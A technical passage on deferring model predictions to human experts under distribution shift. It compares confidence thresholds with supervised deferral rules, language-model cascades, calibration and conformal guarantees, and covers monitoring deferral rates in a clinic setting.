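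The condition holds if the expert is equally accurate on every input. It also holds if the expert does worse on hard cases, as long as their accuracy falls more slowly than the model's. Suppose the expert always makes half as many errors as the model. On an input with m = 0.9, the expert's accuracy is 0.95 and the gap is 0.05. On one with m = 0.6, the expert's accuracy is only 0.80, but the gap is 0.20, so a confidence threshold still defers the input where the expert helps more first. If the expert's accuracy fell to 0.55 instead, the gap on the harder input would be −0.05, and deferring it would add errors.

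Distribution shift can preserve the order or break it. If a new scanner changes an image's colours in a way that confuses the model but not a doctor, the gap grows where the model's confidence falls, which preserves the order. Blur that affects the model and the doctor equally, as in the earlier blurry-camera example, can break it.

### Two groups and 200 deferrals

Suppose a clinic has 400 cases and an expert with time to review 200 of them. On the 200 cases in group P, the model is right 60% of the time and the expert 95%. The other 200 cases, group Q, are blurred images on which each is right 50% of the time.

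| Cases deferred | Errors in P | Errors in Q | All errors | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 | 180 | 45% |
| 200 at random | 45 | 100 | 145 | 45% |
| 200 with the lowest confidence (Q) | 80 | 100 | 180 | 40% |
| 200 with the largest gap (P) | 10 | 100 | 110 | 50% |

The uncertainty-based rule uses the expert's time without removing any errors, and even random deferral does better. The uncertainty-based rule still has the lowest selective error, because it keeps the group on which the model is more accurate. The glaucoma study and the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues measured performance only on the cases the model kept, so they could not have detected this advantage of supervised deferral, and their measurements would have made it look like a disadvantage.

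Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, derives a formula for how much accuracy a score gains over random deferral, averaged over all deferral rates:

gain = M × (AUROC for the model − 0.5) − E × (AUROC for the expert − 0.5).

M is the model's accuracy times its error rate, and E is the same product for the expert. The AUROC for the expert measures how well the same score ranks the expert's errors. In the example, confidence has an AUROC of 0.55 for the model and 0.78 for the expert, so the gain is 0.012 − 0.056 = −0.044. On average, deferring by confidence is therefore 4.4 percentage points less accurate than deferring at random. A score that mainly reflects difficulty shared by the model and the expert raises both AUROCs, so detecting the model's errors well does not guarantee a useful deferral rule.

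### Specialists and noisy labels

The same problem appears with real classifiers in Jitkrittum and colleagues' cascade from a small general network to a larger expert network specialised in dogs. To see how much information about the expert could help, the researchers ran both networks on every image and deferred according to the difference in their confidence. A real cascade cannot do this, because it is meant to avoid running the larger network. When the expert had trained on all the images, this rule did little better than using the small network's confidence alone. When the expert had trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog images, the rule did much better, because deferring on the small network's confidence alone sent the expert many non-dog images.

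The advantage of the fitted rules was largest at low deferral rates. Dogs make up about 12% of the classes, so once a rule has deferred every dog, any further images it defers are ones on which the specialist is weak.

In a second experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. A ResNet 8 deferred to a slightly larger ResNet 14. Both had trained on the noisy labels, so neither could learn those classes. A confidence threshold tends to defer images from those classes first, although the larger network does no better on them. Fitted deferral rules were more accurate than the threshold over a wide range of deferral rates.

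The fitted rules did better because they sometimes used very low confidence as a reason to keep a case rather than defer it. Deferring only cases with confidence between two thresholds might work about as well, but developers would need data on the expert to set the lower threshold.

Fitting a deferral rule does not always help. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that if the expert's errors can't be predicted from the model's output, the best estimate of the expert's accuracy is a constant, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold. Predicting the expert's confidence also adds little if the expert's probabilities are exactly right, because an accurate model already estimates the same probabilities.

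Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, found that neither confidence nor a supervised rule was reliable for deferring to specialists on medical images. Their expert had trained on only 20% of the images outside its speciality. On skin lesions, confidence did extremely badly, while the supervised rule, trained on the difference in correctness between the expert and the model, did well but varied between runs. On tissue images, the supervised rule failed, possibly because it overfitted. The methods performed similarly on clean data.

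### Predicting rescues and harms

Deferral changes the result only when exactly one of the two is right. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rescue Routing*, call it a rescue when the expert corrects the model's error, and a harm when the expert replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The gap is the difference between their probabilities:

e(x) − m(x) = P(rescue) − P(harm).

If the model and the expert err independently, deferring a case from group P has a 38% chance of a rescue and a 3% chance of a harm. In group Q, both chances are 25%. A perfect predictor of the model's errors would still defer group Q first, because the model is wrong on 50% of cases in group Q and 40% in group P.

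Wang and colleagues train one small network to predict rescues and another to predict harms, and defer the questions where the first prediction most exceeds the second. With Qwen3-4B deferring to Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, they report an average accuracy over all deferral rates of 68.1%, compared with 67.2% for a predictor of the smaller model's errors and 66.6% for entropy. However, they report that rescues make up 12.4% of the test questions, which conflicts with their results at a 25% deferral rate, which imply at least 17%. The argument for predicting both events is sound, but these results are weak evidence of how much it helps.

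Bouchard's comparison is more informative. He built two-model cascades from a pool of eight language models and trained two rules on the same numerical representations of the question and answer. One rule predicted whether the current model was right, and the other predicted the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one. The table shows how many percentage points each cascade gained over the best single model at the same budget. It also includes mean negentropy, an untrained score that measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are.

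| Benchmark | Mean negentropy | Trained on the model's correctness | Trained on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.93 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| TriviaQA | 5.72 | 5.27 | 7.20 |
| MATH | 2.80 | 2.13 | 3.46 |
| SimpleQA | 8.22 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| LiveCodeBench | 7.01 | 4.65 | 7.32 |

Training on the difference added 1.3 to 2.7 points on four of the five benchmarks. But the untrained score still did better on MMLU and SimpleQA, so learning about the expert does not always make up for the errors of a trained rule.

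When the two rules received only scores based on token probabilities, the choice of target changed the gain by at most 0.6 points. Most of the useful information about the next model therefore seems to come from the content of the questions and answers. This could be a weakness under shift, because a rule that learns which topics the expert handles well may have no useful information about a new one.

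Bouchard tested the rules on questions from the benchmarks used for training. Wang and colleagues also tested on tasks absent from the training data, where predicting rescues and harms beat predicting errors by 0.5 to 1.1 points at a 50% deferral rate. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the paper with the conflicting figures.

### Learning from weighted copies

Soen and colleagues propose another way to fit a deferral rule to a trained model. They make two copies of each held-out example, labelled "keep" and "defer". They weight the "keep" copy by exp(−model loss/γ) and the "defer" copy by exp(−expert loss/γ). If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ = 0.5, a right answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong one 0.14. A small network then learns to predict the label, and the system defers the inputs with the lowest probability of "keep".

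At the minimum of the training loss, that probability is 0.41 in group P and 0.50 in group Q, so the system correctly defers P first. But the method compares the weights by their ratio, not their difference. On an input where the model is right 10% of the time and the expert 30%, the probability is 0.36, so the system would defer this input before group P, even though the expert's advantage is only 0.20, compared with 0.35 in P. Soen and colleagues prove that using different values of γ for the model and the expert can correct this for a given deferral cost. In their main experiments, they used the same value for both, with smoother losses.

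One version of the method was fairly robust across noisy labels, rare classes and specialists, although the rule trained on the difference in correctness beat it in some settings. In every test, the deferral rule was trained on clean held-out data and tested on clean data. The results are therefore evidence of robustness to flawed classifiers, but they don't establish robustness to a shift absent from the deferral rule's training data.

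### When the expert changes after training

A supervised rule may rely on an outdated estimate of the expert's accuracy, while an uncertainty-based rule has no such estimate. Either rule can perform worse than the other. In the table below, the supervised rule always defers group P, as it learned to do before the expert changed, and the uncertainty-based rule always defers group Q. The model's accuracy stays the same, so the clinic would have 180 errors without deferral.

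| Change in the expert | Expert's accuracy in P | Expert's accuracy in Q | Errors, uncertainty-based rule | Errors, supervised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 50% | 180 | 110 |
| Less accurate on every case | 75% | 30% | 220 | 150 |
| Replaced by someone without the speciality | 40% | 50% | 180 | 220 |
| Learns to read group Q | 95% | 95% | 90 | 110 |

The model is 10 points more accurate in P than in Q, so the supervised rule is better whenever the expert's accuracy is more than 10 points higher in P than in Q. If the expert becomes equally accurate everywhere, the condition in Lemma 4.1 holds and confidence gives the right order.

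Expert accuracy can change within hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. To test whether a deferral rule can track such changes, they simulated experts whose accuracy varied over 50 images as it had for three real annotators. They compared a fixed one-stage rule with a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next, including whether the expert's last observed answer was right.

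For the annotator with the sharpest decline, the system was 90.4% accurate with the fixed rule and 93.7% accurate with the adaptive one. The gains for the other two annotators were 2.2 and 0.9 points. When Mou and colleagues replayed the annotators' real answers, the gains were similar, though the smallest was within the margin of error. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired during the day, the adaptive rule raised the system's AUROC for diagnosis from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers had exaggerated the radiologist's decline to make differences between the methods easier to see.

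These experiments do not show that supervised deferral handles a changing expert better than uncertainty does, because they do not test a confidence threshold. At any given moment, the simulated expert is equally accurate on every image, so the best order for deferring images is to start with those where the model's true probability of being correct is lowest. The adaptive rule gains mainly by deferring less when the expert is tired, and a confidence threshold that moved with the expert's accuracy could do the same.

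Most of the gain also came from a schedule learned in training. For the annotator with the sharpest decline, the adaptive rule still reached 93.3% without feedback on the expert's answers. Feedback helped more when the expert's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but even during a temporary 15-point drop, it added only 0.58 points to system accuracy.

A system that relies on feedback learns whether the expert was right only on the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired expert, it cannot detect when they recover. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies deferral rules that keep learning after deployment, including when experts drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing and are sometimes unavailable.

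### Experts the rule has never seen

A hospital may also replace one expert with another. In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) train a deferral rule that adapts to a new expert using that expert's answers on a small set of labeled cases. A radiologist could provide these answers by reading some old images before a work shift. Their main experiments used 50 to 140 such cases.

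One method trains a deferral rule for the average expert and then fine-tunes it on the new expert's answers. A second uses a neural network to summarise those answers and passes the summary to the deferral rule, so the rule needs no further training. One version gives more weight to answers on images similar to the current one, which helps when an expert is poor overall but good at one kind of case.

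A simulation shows why a deferral rule needs more than the experts' average accuracy. Three experts were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and the model did no better than chance on one group of cases. A rule trained on the experts' average accuracy of 59% deferred the same cases whichever expert was available, which was too many for the worst expert and too few for the best. The adaptive rule never deferred to the worst expert and deferred that whole group of cases to the best.

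In tests on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, each simulated expert was perfect on some classes and right with a set probability on the rest. Adapting helped most when the experts had different strengths. As they became more alike, they also became almost equally accurate on every class, and adapting helped less.

Without any answers from a new expert, the second method keeps nearly 99% of cases rather than deferring them. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, but it is dangerous if the expert arrives just as a new scanner makes the model unreliable. The expert's answers on old images would not fully solve this, because they only show how well the expert reads images from the old scanner. The researchers leave the problem of experts who change after training to future work.

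### Human accuracy on shifted images

The kind of deferral that suits a shift depends partly on whether human experts get worse along with the model. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five trained people on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs with the same classes. The people were equally accurate on both sets, while every model did worse on the newer one. On the 590 object classes, human accuracy was 4% higher than the best model's on the original set and 10% higher on the newer one.

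Some of the models' decline may come from the labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) found that the accuracy of 315 networks fell by about 6% to 14% on ImageNetV2, but that the drop was much smaller when any valid label counted as correct. Shankar and colleagues had already allowed for several valid labels per image and still found a decline in every model but not in people.

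Under a shift like this, deferring to a person becomes more valuable on average. A supervised rule trained on the original images would underestimate that value, while an uncertainty-based rule would defer more if the model became less confident. But equal average accuracy does not mean that people were equally accurate on every image, so the result does not show that the images the model is least confident about should be deferred first. The participants were also trained labellers sorting photographs into familiar classes, which is much easier than a radiologist's task when faced with a new disease.

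## Thresholds and deferral rates after a shift

After a shift, a deferral rule can defer far too few or far too many cases even if its uncertainty score still ranks errors well, because developers chose the threshold on older data. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the model made 100 errors and the rule deferred 200 cases, including 70 of the errors. Now suppose a new scanner raises the model's errors to 300 and makes it overconfident, so every uncertainty score halves but the order of the cases stays the same. A case that would have scored 0.40 now scores 0.20, which is below the threshold of 0.30, so the system no longer defers it. The old threshold defers only 80 cases, 60 of them errors. If the clinic lowers the threshold until the system defers 200 cases again, 150 of them are errors.

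Scores can also rise, so that on another scanner the same threshold might defer 600 cases, including 270 of the model's 300 errors, to an expert who has time for only 200. The table assumes the expert errs on 5% of the cases they read.

| Situation after the shift | Cases the expert reads | Errors caught | Selective error | System error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores fall, old threshold | 80 | 60 | 26.1% | 24.4% |
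| Threshold reset to defer 200 | 200 | 150 | 18.75% | 16.0% |
| Scores rise, expert reads all 600 | 600 | 270 | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Scores rise, expert reads the first 200 to arrive | 200 | 90 | 26.3% | 22.0% |

In the last row, the expert reviews 200 cases, as in the second row, but these are an arbitrary third of the deferred cases instead of the most uncertain ones. The model's answers are used for the other 400 deferred cases.

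*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared target coverage with actual coverage on shifted images and found that current methods struggle to reject cases properly. These methods reject images near the boundary between two classes, as designed, but an unfamiliar image far from that boundary can pass the threshold.

### Restoring the deferral rate

The clinic can restore the deferral rate without labels by setting the threshold at the 80th percentile of recent cases' scores. With 500 recent cases, the new rate will usually be within 3.5 percentage points of 20%.

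The reset does not restore the error rate. Selective error is now 18.75%, compared with 3.75% before the shift, and the clinic cannot detect the increase from the scores alone. Rabanser uses an upper bound on selective accuracy, which is overall accuracy divided by coverage. Here the bound is 0.70/0.80, or 87.5%, so even a perfect ranking would leave a selective error of 12.5% at this deferral rate. To get back to 3.75%, the clinic would have to defer at least 27% of cases with a perfect ranking, and more than 60% with the ranking in the example. The clinic needs labels to find out how many cases to defer.

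The example also assumes that all scores fall in proportion. If the old and new scanners run side by side and only the new one lowers the scores, the combined ranking changes too. A single reset threshold then defers too many images from the old scanner and too few from the new one. A separate threshold for each scanner would help, if the system records which scanner took each image.

Developers can reset a supervised rule in the same way if it produces a continuous score, as correctness probes and Jitkrittum and colleagues' fitted rules do. One-stage models are less flexible because developers usually fix the penalty for deferring before training, as in the glaucoma study. Similarly, SelectiveNet learns to predict and abstain together, and Rabanser trained a separate version for each of five target coverages.

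Retraining is not always necessary, however. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the ideal outputs contain both of the probabilities that the optimal rule needs:

e = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer)) and m = p(most likely label) / (1 − p(defer)).

In the earlier example, the outputs were 0.49 for "defer" and 0.36 for the most likely label. Apart from rounding, the formulas convert these back to the original 0.95 for the expert (e) and 0.70 for the model (m), so developers could put an adjustable threshold on e − m. However, a real network's outputs may be far from the ideal. If it gives "defer" a probability of 0.6, the formula gives the expert an impossible accuracy of 1.5. The scores might still rank cases usefully. A new threshold also cannot undo a classifier's specialisation during one-stage training.

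Ease of resetting therefore depends on whether a rule has a usable continuous score, and many supervised rules have one.

### Calibrated cascades

A clinic that knows the cost of deferral needs error probabilities, not just a ranking, to apply Chow's rule. *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) estimates these probabilities for a cascade of two language models. The raw score depends on the margin between the two most likely tokens, averaged over the small model's answer. Isotonic regression then fits a non-decreasing step function from this score to the share of wrong answers. The system defers when the estimated error probability exceeds a threshold chosen to minimise cost at a required accuracy.

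On 75,000 search queries from a photo-management system, this reduced the average gap between stated and actual error rates from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte reports an F1 score of 0.91 at a cost 31% lower than using the large model for every query. But for deferred queries, the cost formula includes only the large model, although the small model has to run first to produce the score used to decide whether to defer. The reported costs imply that the system deferred about 53% of queries, so the saving is about 13% when both models are counted.

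Recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix ranking errors, so UCCI's advantage over its competitors must come from the raw score or the choice of threshold. Kotte instead attributes most of the cascade's value to calibration.

Calibration also goes out of date after a shift. If answers with a raw score of 0.3 were wrong 10% of the time before the shift and 40% afterwards, the calibration function fitted on the earlier data still returns 10%. Kotte acknowledges that a shift requires recalibration but does not test one. The theoretical bound on calibration error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labelled examples, so halving the bound takes eight times as many examples.

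Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, use labelled data to test thresholds instead. Their system passes questions about telecommunications from a small model to a larger one or to a human expert, whose answer counts as correct. It accepts a pair of thresholds, one for uncertainty and one for confidence, only if the calibration data provide strong evidence that the system's answers differ from the expert's on at most a share α of questions. The test uses

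p = exp(−2N × (α − observed disagreement)²),

where N is the number of calibration questions, and the observed disagreement must be below α. In their main experiment, N is 100, α is 0.3 and p must be at most 0.01. The system can therefore disagree with the expert on at most 14 of the 100 questions, even though the limit is 30%.

This guarantee holds however poor the scores are, because poor scores only mean that more questions go to the human. But it requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. To account for a shift, Hou and colleagues subtract the total variation distance from α. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. At a distance of 0.15, even zero disagreements in 100 questions would fail the test, and every question would go to the human. The distributions include the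 correct answers as well as the questions, so unlabelled questions are enough to estimate the distance only if the relation between questions and answers has not changed.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Developers compute a nonconformity score for each of a set of labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on. The score can be 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label. For a 90% probability with 99 calibration cases, they use the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. The set for a new case contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

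The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old cases and the new one is equally likely. The score of the new case's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 0.90. This holds for any model, though a poor one produces large sets.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) turns this into a deferral rule. The system keeps a case if the set contains exactly one label and otherwise chooses an expert from a pool. It estimates which labels each expert confuses from a sample of that expert's answers. It does not train a network on those answers, so replacing an expert requires only a new sample.

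The 90% coverage applies to all cases together, not to the subset the model keeps. Suppose the prediction sets miss the correct label in 100 of 1,000 cases. If the model keeps 600 cases and all 100 misses are among them, the selective error is 16.7%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested conformal prediction when exchangeability fails. They used five variables to predict intervals for the noise of aircraft wing sections. On unshifted data, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. When the researchers resampled the test data to make some conditions more common, coverage fell to 82.2%.

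### Weighting old cases

To correct for covariate shift, Tibshirani and colleagues weight each calibration case by the density ratio w(x), which is how many times as common its input is after the shift as before. Calibration case i then counts for

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

when they compute the cut-off, where x is the new input. With the true ratios, the intervals contained the right value 90.8% of the time.

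Weighting reduces the effective sample size. Suppose one kind of image makes up 10% of 100 calibration cases but 50% of cases after the shift. These images get a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of 0.56. The standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², gives an effective sample size of 36, so the 100 weighted cases provide about as much information as 36 unweighted ones.

Weighted conformal prediction assigns the new input's own share of the weight to an infinitely high score. With a 90% coverage target, the cut-off becomes infinite if this share exceeds 10%. The prediction set then contains every label, so a rule that keeps only single-label sets defers the case. When the calibration weights add up to 100, this happens to any input with a ratio above 11.1. If the ratios are right, the rule therefore defers very unfamiliar inputs even when the model is confident.

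Estimating the ratios requires unlabelled data from after the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs, then divide its probability for "new" by its probability for "old". With five input variables, the intervals based on these estimates contained the true value 91.0% of the time. Even with so few variables, one type of classifier sometimes gave an input a probability of 1 of being new, which made the ratio infinite, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities. The same problem could arise with images, where a classifier might tell two scanners apart perfectly.

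*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that this method needs an accurate ratio and a shift that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits Podkopaev and Ramdas with a version for label shift. This version needs only one ratio per class, so it is easier to apply when there are few classes. In the earlier glaucoma example, where prevalence fell from 50% to 3%, the ratios are 0.06 for diseased eyes and 1.94 for healthy ones. Neither version handles concept shift, because reweighting old cases does not correct labels that no longer apply.

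### Guarantees for the cases a model keeps

Developers often choose the threshold that keeps the most cases without exceeding a set error rate on the calibration data. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, show that this method is unreliable even without a shift. With 200 simulated calibration cases and a limit of 5%, selective error on new data exceeded the limit in 49% to 73% of trials. Phillips and colleagues' thresholds also missed a strict target on unshifted questions.

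A certified threshold is set using an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. Zhou and Wang allowed the error rate to exceed its limit in up to 10% of trials. When they mixed six simulated groups of cases at random, thresholds set with the two tightest bounds exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, thresholds set with the same bounds exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials.

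Failures on real data depended on which groups were missing from the calibration data. One test used a detector of AI-generated images, with a 20% limit on selective error and some image generators missing from the calibration data. The certified threshold failed in every trial where the three hardest generators were all missing, and it never failed when at most one of them was missing.

Zhou and Wang also tried computing a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. In the simulations, this reduced failures to between 0% and 7%, but at a limit of 10% it cut coverage from 62% to 2%, which would leave nearly every case to an expert.

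In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) require a minimum coverage as well as a maximum selective error. Under covariate shift, certifying the error limit requires labelled cases from before the shift, and certifying coverage requires unlabelled cases from after it. The margin needed on each requirement shrinks with the square root of its sample size, so halving both margins takes about four times as many cases of each kind.

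The method from Liu, Qiao and colleagues certifies no threshold if the evidence is too weak. Of 1,024 simulated settings, it certified a threshold in 583 when given the exact density ratios, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. All the certified thresholds met both requirements. The method certified none when the data shifted from SQuAD to questions about news articles. The researchers also prove that if developers know only an upper limit on the density ratio, no method can succeed for every possible shift, however much data it has.

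These guarantees work with any score, whether it comes from an uncertainty estimate or a supervised rule, so they do not favour either family.

### An uncertain deferral rule

Conformal prediction can also show when a supervised rule's deferral decision is uncertain. Fang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply it to that decision, so the output can be "keep", "defer" or both. They test two responses to this uncertainty, abstention and consensus prediction. The latter presumably relies on agreement between the model and the expert. In the 2026 journal version, they report safer decisions on tasks that include image and hate-speech classification.

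Conformal calibration could help when a supervised rule scores the model and the expert almost equally. It would not correct a confident mistake, such as that of the rule that learned to defer images from an old camera. It also assumes that the expert's behaviour stays the same, so a tired or newly hired expert could invalidate the guarantee even if the images do not change.

### Monitoring after deployment

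A clinic can monitor the deferral rate without labels. If a rule normally defers 20% of cases, the number deferred per 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 13, so 80 or 600 deferrals would clearly indicate a shift. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) turns this idea into a formal test. It derives a bound on coverage (the share of cases not deferred) that holds with high probability on unshifted data, and treats a violation as evidence of a shift.

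A constant deferral rate does not prove that nothing is wrong, as the example of the repaired camera showed. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, also recommend statistical tests that compare the features of old and new inputs. In the mammography study, such tests detected scanner changes that mostly did not show up in the predicted probabilities. A detected change may be harmless, though, and no test on inputs can detect a pure concept shift.

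The expert's answers on deferred cases provide further evidence without extra work. In the 1,000-case example, 35% of the model's answers on deferred cases were wrong before the shift and 75% were wrong when the scores fell, so the expert would overrule the model about twice as often. The expert's answers could also reveal a concept shift if the expert knows that the relation between images and diagnoses has changed. But they provide little evidence about confident errors, because the model doesn't defer those cases.

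To find confident errors, the clinic needs labels for a random sample of the cases the model keeps. If scores fall and the clinic still uses the old threshold, a sample of 100 would contain about 26 errors, compared with about 4 before the shift. If the clinic fixes the threshold in advance, it needs at least 45 labeled cases, with the model correct on all of them, to show with 90% confidence that selective error is below 5%. If it searches 200 candidate thresholds on the same data, it needs at least 149 cases under the tightest bound that Zhou and Wang tested.

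Checking system error also requires knowing whether the expert is right, which may take a biopsy or a later diagnosis. A sample of this size can show that a threshold no longer works but is usually too small to refit a supervised rule that must distinguish many groups of images.
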